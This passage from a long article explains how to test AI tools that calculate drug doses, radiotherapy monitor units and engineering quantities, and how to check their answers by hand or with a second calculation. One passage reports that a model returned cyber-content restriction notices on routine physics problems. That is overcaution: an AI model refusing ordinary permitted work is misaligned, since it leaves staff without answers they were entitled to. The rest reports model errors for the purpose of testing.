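A slip gives 8.1 or 810. A physicist who knows that the machine delivers roughly 1 cGy per monitor unit, and that this reading was for 100 monitor units, would expect about 100 cGy and notice either error.

Medical physicists have not yet reviewed the benchmark's problems, and none has answered them under the same conditions as the models, so there is no human score for comparison. Every problem supplies its inputs, so a good score does not show that a model can find the right figure in a patient's record. Nusrat is a resident at Prime Intellect, which hosts the benchmark and ran all the models. Nusrat also used Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, to help read the responses. These limitations hardly affect the inverse-square finding, which anyone can confirm from the geometry. They matter more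 for the exact scores, which did not reliably separate the top four models.

### Choosing the tasks

The best source of test cases is finished work that someone has checked carefully. A hospital pharmacy could take twenty recent orders, including some for a small child, a patient with poor kidney function and a drug that the pharmacy stocks in two strengths, and remove the patients' details. Ordinary cases alone would make the tool look better than it is. In Nusrat's test, most of the models below the top four did worst at level 3, the level closest to clinical work.

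The tool also has to start where the work starts. If staff will paste in a patient's notes and ask for a dose, a test that hands over the weight and the blood result in a tidy list leaves out the part where the tool has to find them. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, looked at this part of the job. They took vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure from real hospital records and presented the same measurements in three ways: as structured data, in a fixed sentence, and in varied wording taken from real clinical notes. Then they put four kinds of question to 17 models:

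- Retrieval: what was the heart rate at a given time?
- Arithmetic: what was the mean arterial pressure, which combines two blood pressure figures?
- Comparison: when did the temperature first rise above a threshold?
- Aggregation: how many of the readings were abnormal?

Most of the models got more than 85 per cent of the retrieval questions right, but some scored below 15 per cent on comparison and aggregation. Accuracy also fell when the same measurements were given in the wording of clinical notes. Most of the 17 models were small, and the strongest, GPT-5, is more than a year old, so current flagship models would probably score higher. (The size of the test is uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues give a total of 1,624 questions but their counts for each task add up to 1,424.) Still, the study suggests that it is useful to test with notes in their original form and to include questions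 that require comparing or counting entries.

Some of the models in the study had extra training on medical text. That training sometimes made them more than 30 per cent worse with numbers than the general models they came from. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product built for medicine calculates better than a general one.

With an AI scribe, the wrong value can enter before anyone calculates anything. These tools listen to a consultation and write the note for the patient's record, and often a letter to the patient as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, about errors such as these:

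- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of damage that the test had not found.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

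The notes that AI scribes produce read well, so a busy clinician may sign them after a glance. Healthwatch England found that patients were often the ones who noticed mistakes. According to Stanciuc, the health service in England uses 27 scribes, and the medicines regulator has not classified them as medical devices, a classification that would require safety testing before use. Much of the testing therefore falls to the surgeries and hospitals that use them.

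A surgery could test an AI scribe by having two colleagues read out a prepared consultation and comparing the note with the script. The script should include details that are easy to mishear or drop, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", milligrams and micrograms, two drugs with similar names, and a result that depends on the word "no". A second reading with background noise or a different accent would be worth the extra few minutes.

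Tools that answer questions need another kind of test, because the answer may misdescribe the research behind it. In the University of Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence, the AI tool for physicians, researchers asked the tool specific questions about drug treatment, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health science librarians. They also compared the answers with the sources and found that the tool had summarised some sources inaccurately. For a heart drug, it gave a dose that UW School of Pharmacy describes as dangerously high. A test that only checked whether each answer cited a genuine reference could have missed both problems.

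OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use its tool, and Pharmacy Times (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 200 million clinical consultations so far. A few specific questions can show that a serious error is possible, but not how often it occurs across all that use. Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the study, advises using such tools together with other resources.

### Getting the right answers from another source

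A tester needs reference answers that do not come from the tool or a similar model, because any error shared by the tool and the reference answers will count as correct. MedCalc-Bench, for example, used language models to help derive its reference answers. Nusrat cites a later physician-supervised audit that flagged 27.3 per cent of them as probable errors. If the audit is right, a model that calculated perfectly would be marked wrong on more than a quarter of the questions.

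Writing a program to produce the answers avoids that problem but can introduce another. Nusrat had two programs calculate the answers to 60,000 problems, and they agreed almost to the last digit. However, both programs followed the same written specification, and an AI coding assistant had helped write all three. After the models finished, Nusrat read the official US guidance on shielding radiotherapy rooms and found that some problems departed from it on one point and left another open. Twelve answers that the grader had rejected, from six models, followed the guidance or its worked examples. Comparing the two programs could not have revealed this, just as the second calculation at Gimli could not reveal a factor that both calculations shared.

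For a small test, the safest reference answer is usually a worked example from the official document or a past case that two people solved separately. When the tool disagrees with the reference, the tester should check both, because assuming the reference is always right will sometimes lead the tester to mark a better answer wrong.

In some fields, professionals do not agree on a reference. Doctors who switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another use a conversion table to find a dose of similar strength. *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, an interview study of hospital staff, found that departments used different tables, taken from textbooks, phone apps or memory. One pharmacist asked three doctors to convert the same skin patch to oral morphine and got three different answers. Such a hospital has to choose one table before it can test an AI tool, and that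 choice will probably make its staff more consistent too.

Some AI tools write code that people then use for calculations. In *Silent numerical failures in large language model–generated pharmacokinetic simulation code*, Omote (2026) assesses such code using the criteria for validating computer-controlled infusions of the anaesthetic propofol. The check has to compare numbers, because a program can run without an error message and still give the wrong concentration.

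The same questions about reference answers apply to vendors' own tests. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which its new dose-checking tool outperformed general AI models. Doximity released the research itself and has an interest in the result. Its claim may be correct, but a hospital should ask who wrote the questions, where the reference answers came from, and whether the general models had access to the same drug references. The hospital should then test the product on its own cases.

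### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance determines which errors a test can detect, so it has to be smaller than the smallest error that matters. The isocentric problems have a tolerance of 1 per cent, and omitting the correction changes the answer by at least 3 per cent, so the grader caught the error. With the 5 per cent tolerance that MedCalc-Bench originally used, an answer of 317 MU would have passed.

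A tolerance can also be too tight, rejecting answers that differ only through rounding. To find the right size, Nusrat changed the inputs by up to 0.05 per cent, recorded how far the answers moved, and allowed for the rounding of the final figure. Someone with a calculator can estimate this roughly by doing the calculation twice, once rounding at every step and once rounding only at the end. The tolerance should be slightly larger than the difference between the two results.

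Small errors will still get through. Two minor corrections in the beam-calibration protocol change the result so little that the grader never detected their omission at level 3. A test can also be too easy to pass by guessing. The results of the full calibration task vary so little from machine to machine that the same answer every time would have been right for 29 per cent of the problems. Using cases with widely different answers avoids this.

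The opioid study shows how a tolerance can reflect clinical risk. Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, tested 13 models and used two ranges: a tight one of 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose, and a broad one of 0.6 to 1.7 times. Suppose that a conversion table counts 1 mg of oral oxycodone as 1.5 mg of oral morphine, and that a patient takes 20 mg of oxycodone a day:

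- Expected dose: 20 mg × 1.5 = 30 mg of morphine a day
- Tight range: 25.5 to 34.5 mg
- Broad range: 18 to 51 mg

A model that treated the two drugs as equally strong would answer 20 mg. That answer uses the wrong ratio, and it falls within the broad range but outside the tight one.

A tester also has to decide which dose the tool should report. *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain, explains that doctors commonly reduce the calculated dose by 25 to 50 per cent, because a patient who tolerates one opioid may tolerate another less well. In this example the reduced dose would be 15 to 22.5 mg. An answer of 20 mg could therefore come from a wrong ratio or from a correct conversion followed by a sensible reduction. The question should specify either the calculated or the reduced dose, and the tester should check the tool's working.

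### Changing the numbers and the wording

One correct answer to one question shows little, because staff will use other numbers and phrase the question differently. Marton and colleagues wrote each fictional case in four versions that described the same clinical situation. In a separate test, they asked for conversions between pairs of opioids at random doses, equivalent to 5 to 120 mg of morphine a day.

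When only the dose changed, each model tended to repeat its own wrong ratio for a given pair of drugs. The ratios differed widely between models and between pairs. But the answers changed when a case was reworded, and wording accounted for 76 per cent of the variation among answers to the same case. That percentage does not measure how many milligrams the answers differed by. A test that varied only the doses would have made the model look stable and missed its sensitivity to wording.

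Giving the models reference tables and explanations of the units helped considerably. More than half of them then put a high proportion of their morphine conversions within the tight range, whereas tight accuracy was generally low without this material. The improvement makes sense, since a model that is given the ratio doesn't have to recall it. A hospital should therefore test the tool with the instructions and tables that staff will use, because testing without them would be testing a different set-up. These results come from a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and many of the models evidently remained unreliable even with the tables.

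The number of cases matters too. If a tool fails a task with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| How often the tool fails the task | 5 cases | 20 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times in 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 20 | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 1 time in 100 | 5% | 18% | 45% |

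A short test is good at finding errors that a tool makes consistently, but it can't rule out occasional ones. Five isocentric problems would have been enough to reveal Claude Sonnet 5.5's missing correction, whereas a test of sixty problems would probably miss a decimal slip that occurs once in a hundred calculations. Even GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on 300 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, so people still need to check individual answers.

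Asking the same question again is also worthwhile, because a model can give a different answer. Nusrat ran the five cheapest models again a day later. Each model failed again on 51 to 90 per cent of the problems it had failed the first time. All five scored lower on the second run, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and Nusrat could not tell whether this was chance or a change in how the providers ran the models. Because a provider can change a model without the user noticing, a department should keep its test cases and rerun them from time to time, and always after an announced update.

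### Reading the wrong answers

The tester should record what the tool did and what it should have done for each wrong answer, because a count of errors does not show how to fix them. A recurring error may have a simple remedy. If a tool keeps using pounds, staff can give it the weight in kilograms, and if it uses the wrong opioid ratio, they can supply the table. The tester then has to rerun the cases with new numbers to see whether the remedy worked. Some remedies are not enough. For example, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 more time to reason about the isocentric problems left 14 of 20 answers wrong. If no remedy works, the department can stop using the tool for that task and keep it for others.

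Comparing a wrong answer with the right one often reveals the cause. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio, and some ratios are easy to recognise:

- 10 or 1,000 suggests a decimal slip or a confusion of prefixes.
- 2.2 suggests pounds and kilograms.
- 2, 3 or 4 may mean that the tool gave a day's total as a single dose.
- 1.18 is what remains when someone omits the factor of 0.85 in the Cockcroft–Gault formula, since 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18.

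The ratio can suggest which error occurred, but it can't confirm it. Nusrat matched wrong answers to known errors by their numbers, then read the text of some responses and found that the match was sometimes incorrect.

Some of the right answers need reading too. GPT-6 Luna made two errors in its beam-calibration answers that cancelled closely enough for the final figure to pass. With other inputs, they might not cancel. The tester can't read everything, but a handful of correct answers from the most important task is a reasonable sample.

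A tool can also fail by giving no answer. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 274 of its 300 calculations and got 98.5 per cent of those right. Of the other 26 responses, 15 were notices that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, although the problems were routine physics, and 11 broke off early. A missing answer is safer than a wrong one because it is obvious, but a clinic with patients waiting needs to know how often to expect one.

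Results are more useful recorded by task than as one total. A one-page table is enough, with a row for each task and columns for the number of cases, the number wrong and the largest error. Such a table would have made Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1 out of 20 easy to see.

### What is known about harm to patients

These studies document wrong answers but do not establish that a unit error by generative AI has injured anyone. Nusrat used no patient data, and Marton and colleagues used fictional cases and random doses, so nobody received the doses the models calculated. The scribes' errors did reach real patients' records, but the examples above involve a drug name, a diagnosis and missing or invented instructions, not a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point.

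Such an injury may have occurred without being traced to an AI tool. When a clinician copies a figure from a chatbot into an order, the hospital's system may record only the order and the clinician's name, so an investigator could classify the event as an ordinary prescribing error. Hospitals could reduce this uncertainty by asking, in every report of a dosing error, whether an AI tool supplied or changed the figure.

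There is much firmer evidence that the same kinds of errors cause harm when they come from other sources. The baby in New Zealand died after people wrongly converted millimoles to tablets. Nusrat also mentions a radiotherapy accident that involved the same correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out. The planning software already applied a distance correction for isocentric treatments, and staff applied it again by hand, so every patient who had such a treatment got less radiation than prescribed.

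## Checking a number by hand

Even the best models in Nusrat's test occasionally misplaced a decimal point, so someone still has to check each answer that matters. Much of this checking can be done by hand. The Edmonton crew who got the Boeing's fuel right took about a minute and a half to do so.

Suppose an AI tool has calculated a dose for a child who weighs 20 kg. The drug is imaginary. Its dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and it comes as a liquid with 50 mg in each millilitre. The check has seven steps:

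1. Confirm the inputs at their source. Read the weight from the scale or the child's own chart, and the 5 mg/kg from a drug reference, not from the tool's answer.
2. Write every number with its unit: 5 mg/kg, 20 kg, 50 mg/mL.
3. Carry the units through. Multiplying mg/kg by kg leaves mg, which is the right kind of unit for a dose.
4. Round the numbers and estimate the answer. Here 5 × 20 = 100, so the dose should be about 100 mg. For a child of 18.6 kg the same estimate would do, since the exact answer is 93 mg.
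5. Compare the tool's answer with a known range and with the previous value. If the reference allows 4 to 6 mg/kg, this child's range is 80 to 120 mg. If the last dose was 95 mg, then 100 mg is no surprise.
6. Turn the answer into something physical. 100 mg ÷ 50 mg/mL = 2 mL, which is less than half a teaspoon.
7. Work backwards from the answer. 100 mg ÷ 20 kg = 5 mg/kg, which matches the reference.

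The checker should do every step up to and including the estimate before looking at the tool's answer, because it is hard to make an honest estimate after seeing it.

### Three errors and the steps that catch them

The same example can go wrong in three ways:

- Someone takes the total of 100 mg for a rate, and the tool calculates 100 mg/kg × 20 kg = 2,000 mg. That is 40 mL of liquid instead of 2 mL.
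- The child weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kg, but someone enters 44 kg. The tool calculates 5 mg/kg × 44 kg = 220 mg, or 4.4 mL.
- The child needs a different drug, with a dose of 5 micrograms/kg, which comes as a liquid with 50 micrograms per mL. The right dose is 100 micrograms, or 2 mL. The tool reads micrograms as milligrams and answers 100 mg, a thousand times too much. That would take 2,000 mL, or two litres.

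The table shows how each step performs if the checker does it alone and otherwise relies on the figures in the tool's working.

| Step | 2,000 mg instead of 100 mg | 220 mg instead of 100 mg | 100 mg instead of 100 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inputs | Catches it: the reference has 5 mg/kg | Catches it: the scale reads 44 lb | Catches it: the reference has micrograms |
| Write and carry the units | Misses it: the kilograms cancel | Catches it only if "lb" is still on the page | Misses it: the kilograms cancel |
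| Estimate | Misses it: 100 × 20 = 2,000 | Misses it: 5 × 44 = 220 | Misses it: 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Known range | Catches it | Misses it if the range is per kilogram | Catches it |
| Previous value | Catches it | Catches it, from the last weight or the last dose | Catches it |
| Physical amount | Catches it: 40 mL | Misses it: 4.4 mL looks normal | Catches it: two litres |
| Work backwards | Catches it: 100 mg/kg | Misses it if the checker divides by 44 kg | Catches it if the checker compares units as well as digits |

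The estimate misses all three errors because it starts from the same wrong figures as the tool. Used this way, it catches only arithmetic slips, such as 5 × 20 = 1,000. An estimate catches much more when the checker confirms the inputs first. A checker who has read 5 mg/kg in the reference and 20 kg on the scale expects 100 mg, and neither 2,000 mg nor 220 mg matches that.

The physical amount can also be misleading. If the checker misreads the bottle's label in the same way as the tool misread the dose, 100 mg ÷ 50 mg/mL gives 2 mL, which looks fine.

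### Finding a wrong weight

Of the three errors, the pounds error gets past the most steps, because 220 mg is the correct dose for a child who really weighs 44 kg. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a real case in which an emergency department nurse entered a 17-month-old girl's weight as 25 kg instead of 25 pounds. She was prescribed 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day, and had taken four doses when her mother, a medical student, saw the weight on the discharge papers and called the hospital. A doctor reduced the dose to 113 mg, and the girl recovered with only mild diarrhoea.

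Working backwards would have exposed this error only if the checker had used the girl's real weight:

- With the recorded weight: 225 mg ÷ 25 kg = 9 mg/kg
- With the real weight: 225 mg ÷ 11.3 kg = 20 mg/kg

The corrected order comes to 10 mg/kg. A checker who divided the dose by the weight on the screen would have got 9 mg/kg, which is close enough to 10 that it would not have looked wrong.

It would have been easier to question the weight. According to the growth charts that Bokser cites, only about 2 per cent of girls that age weigh more than 12.9 kg. Bokser also suggests that a new weight should normally be within about 10 per cent of the previous one. A child who has grown a lot since the last visit will fall outside that range, but weighing the child again takes only a moment.

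Bokser also wonders whether a clinician who had to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds" would have realised that it couldn't be the weight of the toddler in front of her. She might have, which is a reason to copy the inputs onto paper instead of glancing at them on a screen, and to convert them into whichever unit the checker can picture. Bokser cites 479 reports of errors in measuring or recording weight, and in 322 of them the error reached the patient.

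### Ranges and physical amounts

A range is useful only if the checker has it to hand. *Will a drug error harm the next child you treat*, an article for emergency departments, recommends a laminated chart of the usual doses of the 25 drugs staff most often give children. With the chart on the wall, an order for 2,500 mg of amoxicillin instead of 250 mg will seem odd.

Errors of that size are common enough to justify the chart. *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses* cites a children's hospital where 8 per cent of medication incidents involved a tenfold error. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* covers a newborn intensive care unit where 11 error reports had enough detail to identify what went wrong. Six described decimal errors, and five of those made the infusion ten times too fast.

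Converting a dose into vials or tablets makes a tenfold error easier to see, but someone still has to act on it. Manias (2012), in *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, discusses a woman who went to an emergency department after a seizure. The doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, which stops seizures, and the nurse read it as 8,000 mg. The drug came in vials of 250 mg:

- Ordered: 800 ÷ 250 = 3.2, so four vials
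- Given: 8,000 ÷ 250 = 32 vials

The nurse collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to hold the dose. Doctors, other nurses and a pharmacist were nearby, but she asked nobody to check the calculation, and nobody commented on the vials. The patient died within minutes of the infusion.

Manias thinks the nurse was probably trying hard to get a difficult job done. She argues that an order so unusual and awkward to carry out is far more likely to be an error than a peculiarity of the doctor or patient. The San Francisco nurse with 39 tablets rightly suspected a problem but still went ahead. I think it helps to decide beforehand what amount should stop the work. A ward could agree that anyone who needs more than five vials for one dose must call the person who wrote the order. Then the nurse doesn't have to judge during a busy shift whether her doubt is worth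 bothering someone about.

### Writing numbers so that nobody misreads them

A correct answer can still become a wrong dose if someone misreads it. Three rules prevent the most dangerous misreadings:

| Don't write | Because a reader may see | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 mg | 50 mg | 5 mg |
| .5 mg | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| 5 µg | 5 mg | 5 micrograms, or 5 mcg |

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, lets them choose most of their own abbreviations but bans notation that breaks either of the first two rules. Its *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List* explains that readers miss the decimal point. ISMP Canada's *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations* has the same two rules and warns of tenfold errors.

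The third rule varies slightly between sources. ISMP (2024) and its Canadian counterpart both recommend replacing "µg" with "mcg", while *Error Prone Abbreviations, Dose Expressions, Symbols, Drug Abbreviations and Stems* accepts either "mcg" or "micrograms". The full word seems safer where there is room, since "mcg" is only one letter away from "mg". ISMP also recommends writing "nanogram", "thousand" and "million" in full, which is good advice for budgets too.

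The Joint Commission's *Official "Do Not Use" List* allows trailing zeros only where they show how precise a measurement is, as in laboratory results, and never in medication orders. A patient's record can therefore correctly list a creatinine level of 1.0, and anyone who copies it into a calculation should check that it hasn't become 10. Software can also add trailing zeros. For example, a program that prints every number to one decimal place will turn 5 mg into 5.0 mg. People who use an AI tool can put the three rules in its instructions, then search the draft for ".0" and "µg" in case the draft breaks them. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations* applies the rules to speech, electronic messages and printed labels as well as handwriting.

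A number sometimes needs a more specific label than its unit. One error that Nusrat planted in the benchmark's checking problems was to report the monitor units (MU) for a whole course of radiotherapy instead of for one session. Both figures are in MU, so the label has to be "MU per session". Similarly, a drug amount in mg needs the label "mg per dose" or "mg per day".

### A second example: stone for a car park

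Outside medicine there is often no published range, and the checker has to make one. Suppose a contractor is building a car park 120 metres long and 80 metres wide on a layer of crushed stone 150 mm deep. An engineer has asked an AI tool how many tonnes to order. Before reading the answer, she makes a rough estimate on paper:

- Area: about 100 m × 100 m = 10,000 m²
- Volume: 10,000 m² × 0.15 m = 1,500 m³
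- Weight: 1,500 m³ × 2 tonnes/m³ = 3,000 tonnes
- Lorries: 3,000 tonnes ÷ 20 tonnes per lorry = 150 loads

She rounded one side up and the other down, so the errors partly cancel. She is fairly sure of the depth but less sure of the density, and she would be surprised by a result below 2,000 or above 4,500 tonnes. She writes down this range too, because she might be tempted to widen it after seeing the answer.

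The tool's answer is 30,240 tonnes. That is ten times her estimate, and a factor of ten suggests a decimal slip. At 20 tonnes a load it would take 1,512 lorries. If the site can unload 30 a day, that is 50 working days of deliveries for one car park. Working backwards finds the cause. With the tool's density of 2.1 tonnes per cubic metre:

30,240 tonnes ÷ 2.1 tonnes/m³ ÷ 9,600 m² = 1.5 m

The tool converted 150 mm to 1.5 m instead of 0.15 m, giving a layer of stone that would reach an adult's shoulders. The correct answer is 3,024 tonnes, or 152 loads.

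Suppose instead that the tool gets the depth right but uses the density of loose stone, 1.7 tonnes per cubic metre, when the layer will weigh 2.1 once a roller has compacted it. Its answer is 2,448 tonnes, which is 19 per cent too low. That is still within the engineer's range, and 123 lorries seems as reasonable as 152. She will notice the error only if she knows that stone packs down. Comparing the tonnage per square metre with that of a similar car park the firm has built would help. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance on checking analysis, lists this kind of comparison with independent sources among its methods, and it also covers analysis by AI.

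The method also works for published statistics. The Evangelical Press Association's *Four out of three editors should proofread numbers better* describes a newspaper table of hearing aids sold in the United States, with figures supposedly in millions. The entry for ages 1 to 17 was 1,021, which would be just over a billion hearing aids, more than the country's population. The figures were in thousands. In another story, a college American football player had run 14,444 yards in four seasons. At ten games a season, that is about 360 yards a game, and 100 yards is a good game.

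Scaling a figure down to a place the checker knows can expose errors in the underlying statistic as well as typing errors. In the 1980s a reporter at The Denver Post noticed that the national statistics on missing children didn't match the small number missing from local school districts. The paper's reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, as SRI International's numeracy site recounts.

### Does estimating first help?

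Asking people to estimate an answer first probably helps them catch errors, but the direct evidence is thin. People seldom estimate unless someone asks them to. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites earlier research in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating, and its own experiments show how much students miss when they don't.

In one study, university students used an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to certain problems. Students counted as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer. The calculator added 15 per cent to the answer in the first experiment and 120 per cent in the second. Adding 120 per cent multiplies the answer by 2.2, which is about the same error as confusing pounds and kilograms.

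| Problem | Right answer | Suspicious when 15% too high | Suspicious when 120% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| $6,766 in tuition divided by 12 credit hours | $563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |

When the larger error turned the age into 114, more than a third of the students who used the calculator showed no suspicion. When the tuition came out at about $1,240 an hour, 85 per cent showed no suspicion. Many also accepted 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, although multiplying two positive numbers below 1 can't give more than 1.

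In the first experiment, some students had to wait four seconds for each answer. LaCour and colleagues hoped the students would use the time to make a mental estimate, but the delay made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against estimating first, because nobody told the students to estimate and a rough guess wouldn't have exposed a 15 per cent error. A better test would give two groups the same wrong answers, with errors of a factor of two or more, and have one group write down an estimate beforehand.

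Other results from these experiments support parts of the hand check. In all three, students with better number skills were more likely to become suspicious. When the errors were larger, students who saw the problem as a story about a grandmother or a tuition bill were also more likely to become suspicious than those who saw bare arithmetic. In the third experiment, a chance to win a gift card for good performance raised students' scores on the other maths questions but did not make them more suspicious. So telling staff to be careful may do little, but asking them "how many vials is that?" could help. However, these were students working for course credit, and a pharmacist who handles the same drugs every day has a much better sense of what is normal.

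Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tested the physical step more directly. In three randomised experiments with over 3,200 people, they added a short sentence restating a number in more familiar terms, such as a ratio or a different unit. Readers who saw these sentences were better at spotting figures that the researchers had altered. A follow-up, *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023), reviews other research, which found that converting large government figures to an amount per person makes them easier to understand. For example, most readers can judge a budget of $330 billion more easily as about $1,000 for each person in the United States. The research it reviews also found that rounding helps people remember numbers and estimate from them.

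Some evidence also supports hiding the AI's answer at first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. In another version, people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, and the same pattern of overreliance did not appear. That version also changed the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of forming one's own answer first. But an estimate takes seconds, and this evidence is enough for me to make one before looking at the AI's answer.

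### What a hand check misses

Small errors pass every plausibility check. If the dose in the first example were 3 to 6 per cent too high, as in the radiotherapy problems where the model omitted the inverse-square correction, it would be 103 to 106 mg. That is within the range, is close to the last dose and still has a volume of about 2 mL. Working backwards gives 5.15 to 5.3 mg/kg, and a checker would put the difference down to rounding. Finding such an error requires redoing the whole calculation with the complete formula.

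Larger errors can also pass if the range is broad. Nusrat calculated how well a checker would do by flagging any result outside the middle 95 per cent of correct answers to the same type of problem, without doing any calculation. This checker would catch 37 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the correct results. More than half of the planted errors changed the result by over 20 per cent, but correct results vary so much from case to case that many wrong ones fall within the range. A range for one patient is much narrower. The range of 80 to 120 mg for the 20 kg child would expose any error that doubled or halved a dose of 100 mg, but a range that covered every child on the ward might not.

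A believable value from the wrong patient is even harder to catch. Suppose the tool took a weight of 20 kg from another child's chart, and the child in the bed weighs 16 kg. The right dose is 80 mg, but the tool's 100 mg can pass every step after the first, much like the insulin dose that staff based on a sibling's weight. The first step catches the error only if the checker compares the name and date of birth on the chart with the child's.

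The checker can also make mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Dosage Miscalculations* (2020) quotes a typical human error rate of 3 per cent for simple arithmetic. If an AI tool got 1 in 100 calculations wrong and the checker got 3 in 100 wrong, they would disagree on about 40 of 1,000 calculations, and the checker would be wrong in about 30 of those. When the two answers differ, the checker should therefore go back to the sources and redo the calculation before changing anything.

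## Getting an independent second calculation

Hand checks catch large errors, but finding a missing correction or an error of a few per cent usually takes a full second calculation. How much that calculation adds depends on what the second person sees before starting it.

Suppose an AI tool uses the kidney formula for the 60-year-old woman described earlier and answers 67 mL per minute. It has left out the factor of 0.85 for women, and the right answer is 57. Her doctor could ask a colleague for help in two ways:

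- "I get 67 from (140 − 60) × 60 ÷ 72. Can you confirm that?" The colleague picks up a calculator, gets 67 and agrees.
- "What is this patient's creatinine clearance?" The colleague opens the chart, finds her age, sex, weight and blood result, looks up the formula in the department's reference and gets 57.

The first request tests only the arithmetic, which was right all along. The second can also expose a wrong input or an incomplete formula.

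### What the two calculations should not share

An error can get past two people when it lies in something they both use.

| Both people rely on the same | Errors that both can miss |
|---|---|
| Answer, because the second person saw it first | Almost anything that looks plausible |
| Inputs | A weight from another patient's chart, an old blood result, a price in the wrong currency |
| Method | A missing correction, a wrong conversion factor, a rule meant for other cases |

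Radiotherapy has a good model for independent second calculations. Task Group 114 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommends verifying a treatment's monitor units with a separate algorithm and separate data. Planning software works from stored measurements of the machine's beam, so if the checking program read the same file, one wrong number in it would produce the same wrong dose twice. AAPM (2021) has since published guidelines on such calculations for newer treatments that vary the beam's intensity.

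For a physicist who works alone and also planned the treatment, *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* recommends that a certified dosimetrist, a specialist in planning treatments, independently review the plan. It also recommends recalculating the dose by a method other than the planning system.

The same idea works in an office. Suppose an AI tool estimates the yearly cost of heating a building from its floor area:

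4,000 m² × 150 kWh/m² × £0.08/kWh = £48,000

Adding up last year's heating bills would be a better check than having a colleague repeat the multiplication. The bills would reveal a wrong floor area, an outdated price or a consumption figure meant for another kind of building. They won't total exactly £48,000, because winters differ, so the two people need to decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept.

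### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose a set of figures contains 100 errors, and each of two checkers misses 20 per cent of errors. The first checker leaves 20 errors, and any of those that the second checker also misses remain in the figures.

| How the two checkers are related | Second checker misses, of the 20 left | Share of all errors that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 4% |
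| The second misses half of what the first missed | 10 | 10% |
| Both share the misconception behind all 20 | 20 | 20% |

The calculation is a multiplication:

share that gets through = share the first checker misses × share of those that the second also misses

For independent checkers, this gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. In all three rows, the second checker could find 80 of the 100 errors when working alone, so a colleague's accuracy doesn't show how much they will add. A less accurate colleague who works differently may be more useful. If they miss 30 per cent of errors, independently of the first checker, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent, which is better than the 10 per cent in the middle row.

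Adding more people does nothing about a misconception they all share. At Gimli, for example, every recalculation used a factor in pounds.

### Why three inspectors find less than expected

People working separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) covers nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total inspected spreadsheets. On average, they found 60 per cent of the errors.

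*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that in an experiment Panko ran in 1999, individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and groups of three found 83 per cent. Individuals missed 37 per cent, so three independent inspectors would together have missed 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or 5 per cent, compared with the groups' 17 per cent.

The group discussions probably weren't to blame. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students inspected a spreadsheet individually. The researchers then pooled the corrections from every possible group of three students. These simulated groups corrected an average of 81 per cent of the errors, almost the same as Panko's real groups.

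These results could arise because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and each person finds 95 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each person finds 31 per cent. The average person then finds 63 per cent overall. Three people who don't confer will together find practically all the easy errors but only 67 per cent of the hard ones, or 84 per cent overall.

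Some errors are much harder to find. Panko describes a study by Anderson in which experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors had detection rates below 10 per cent, and more than 40 per cent of the developers missed even the simplest ones. If three people each have a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error, all three will miss it 73 per cent of the time.

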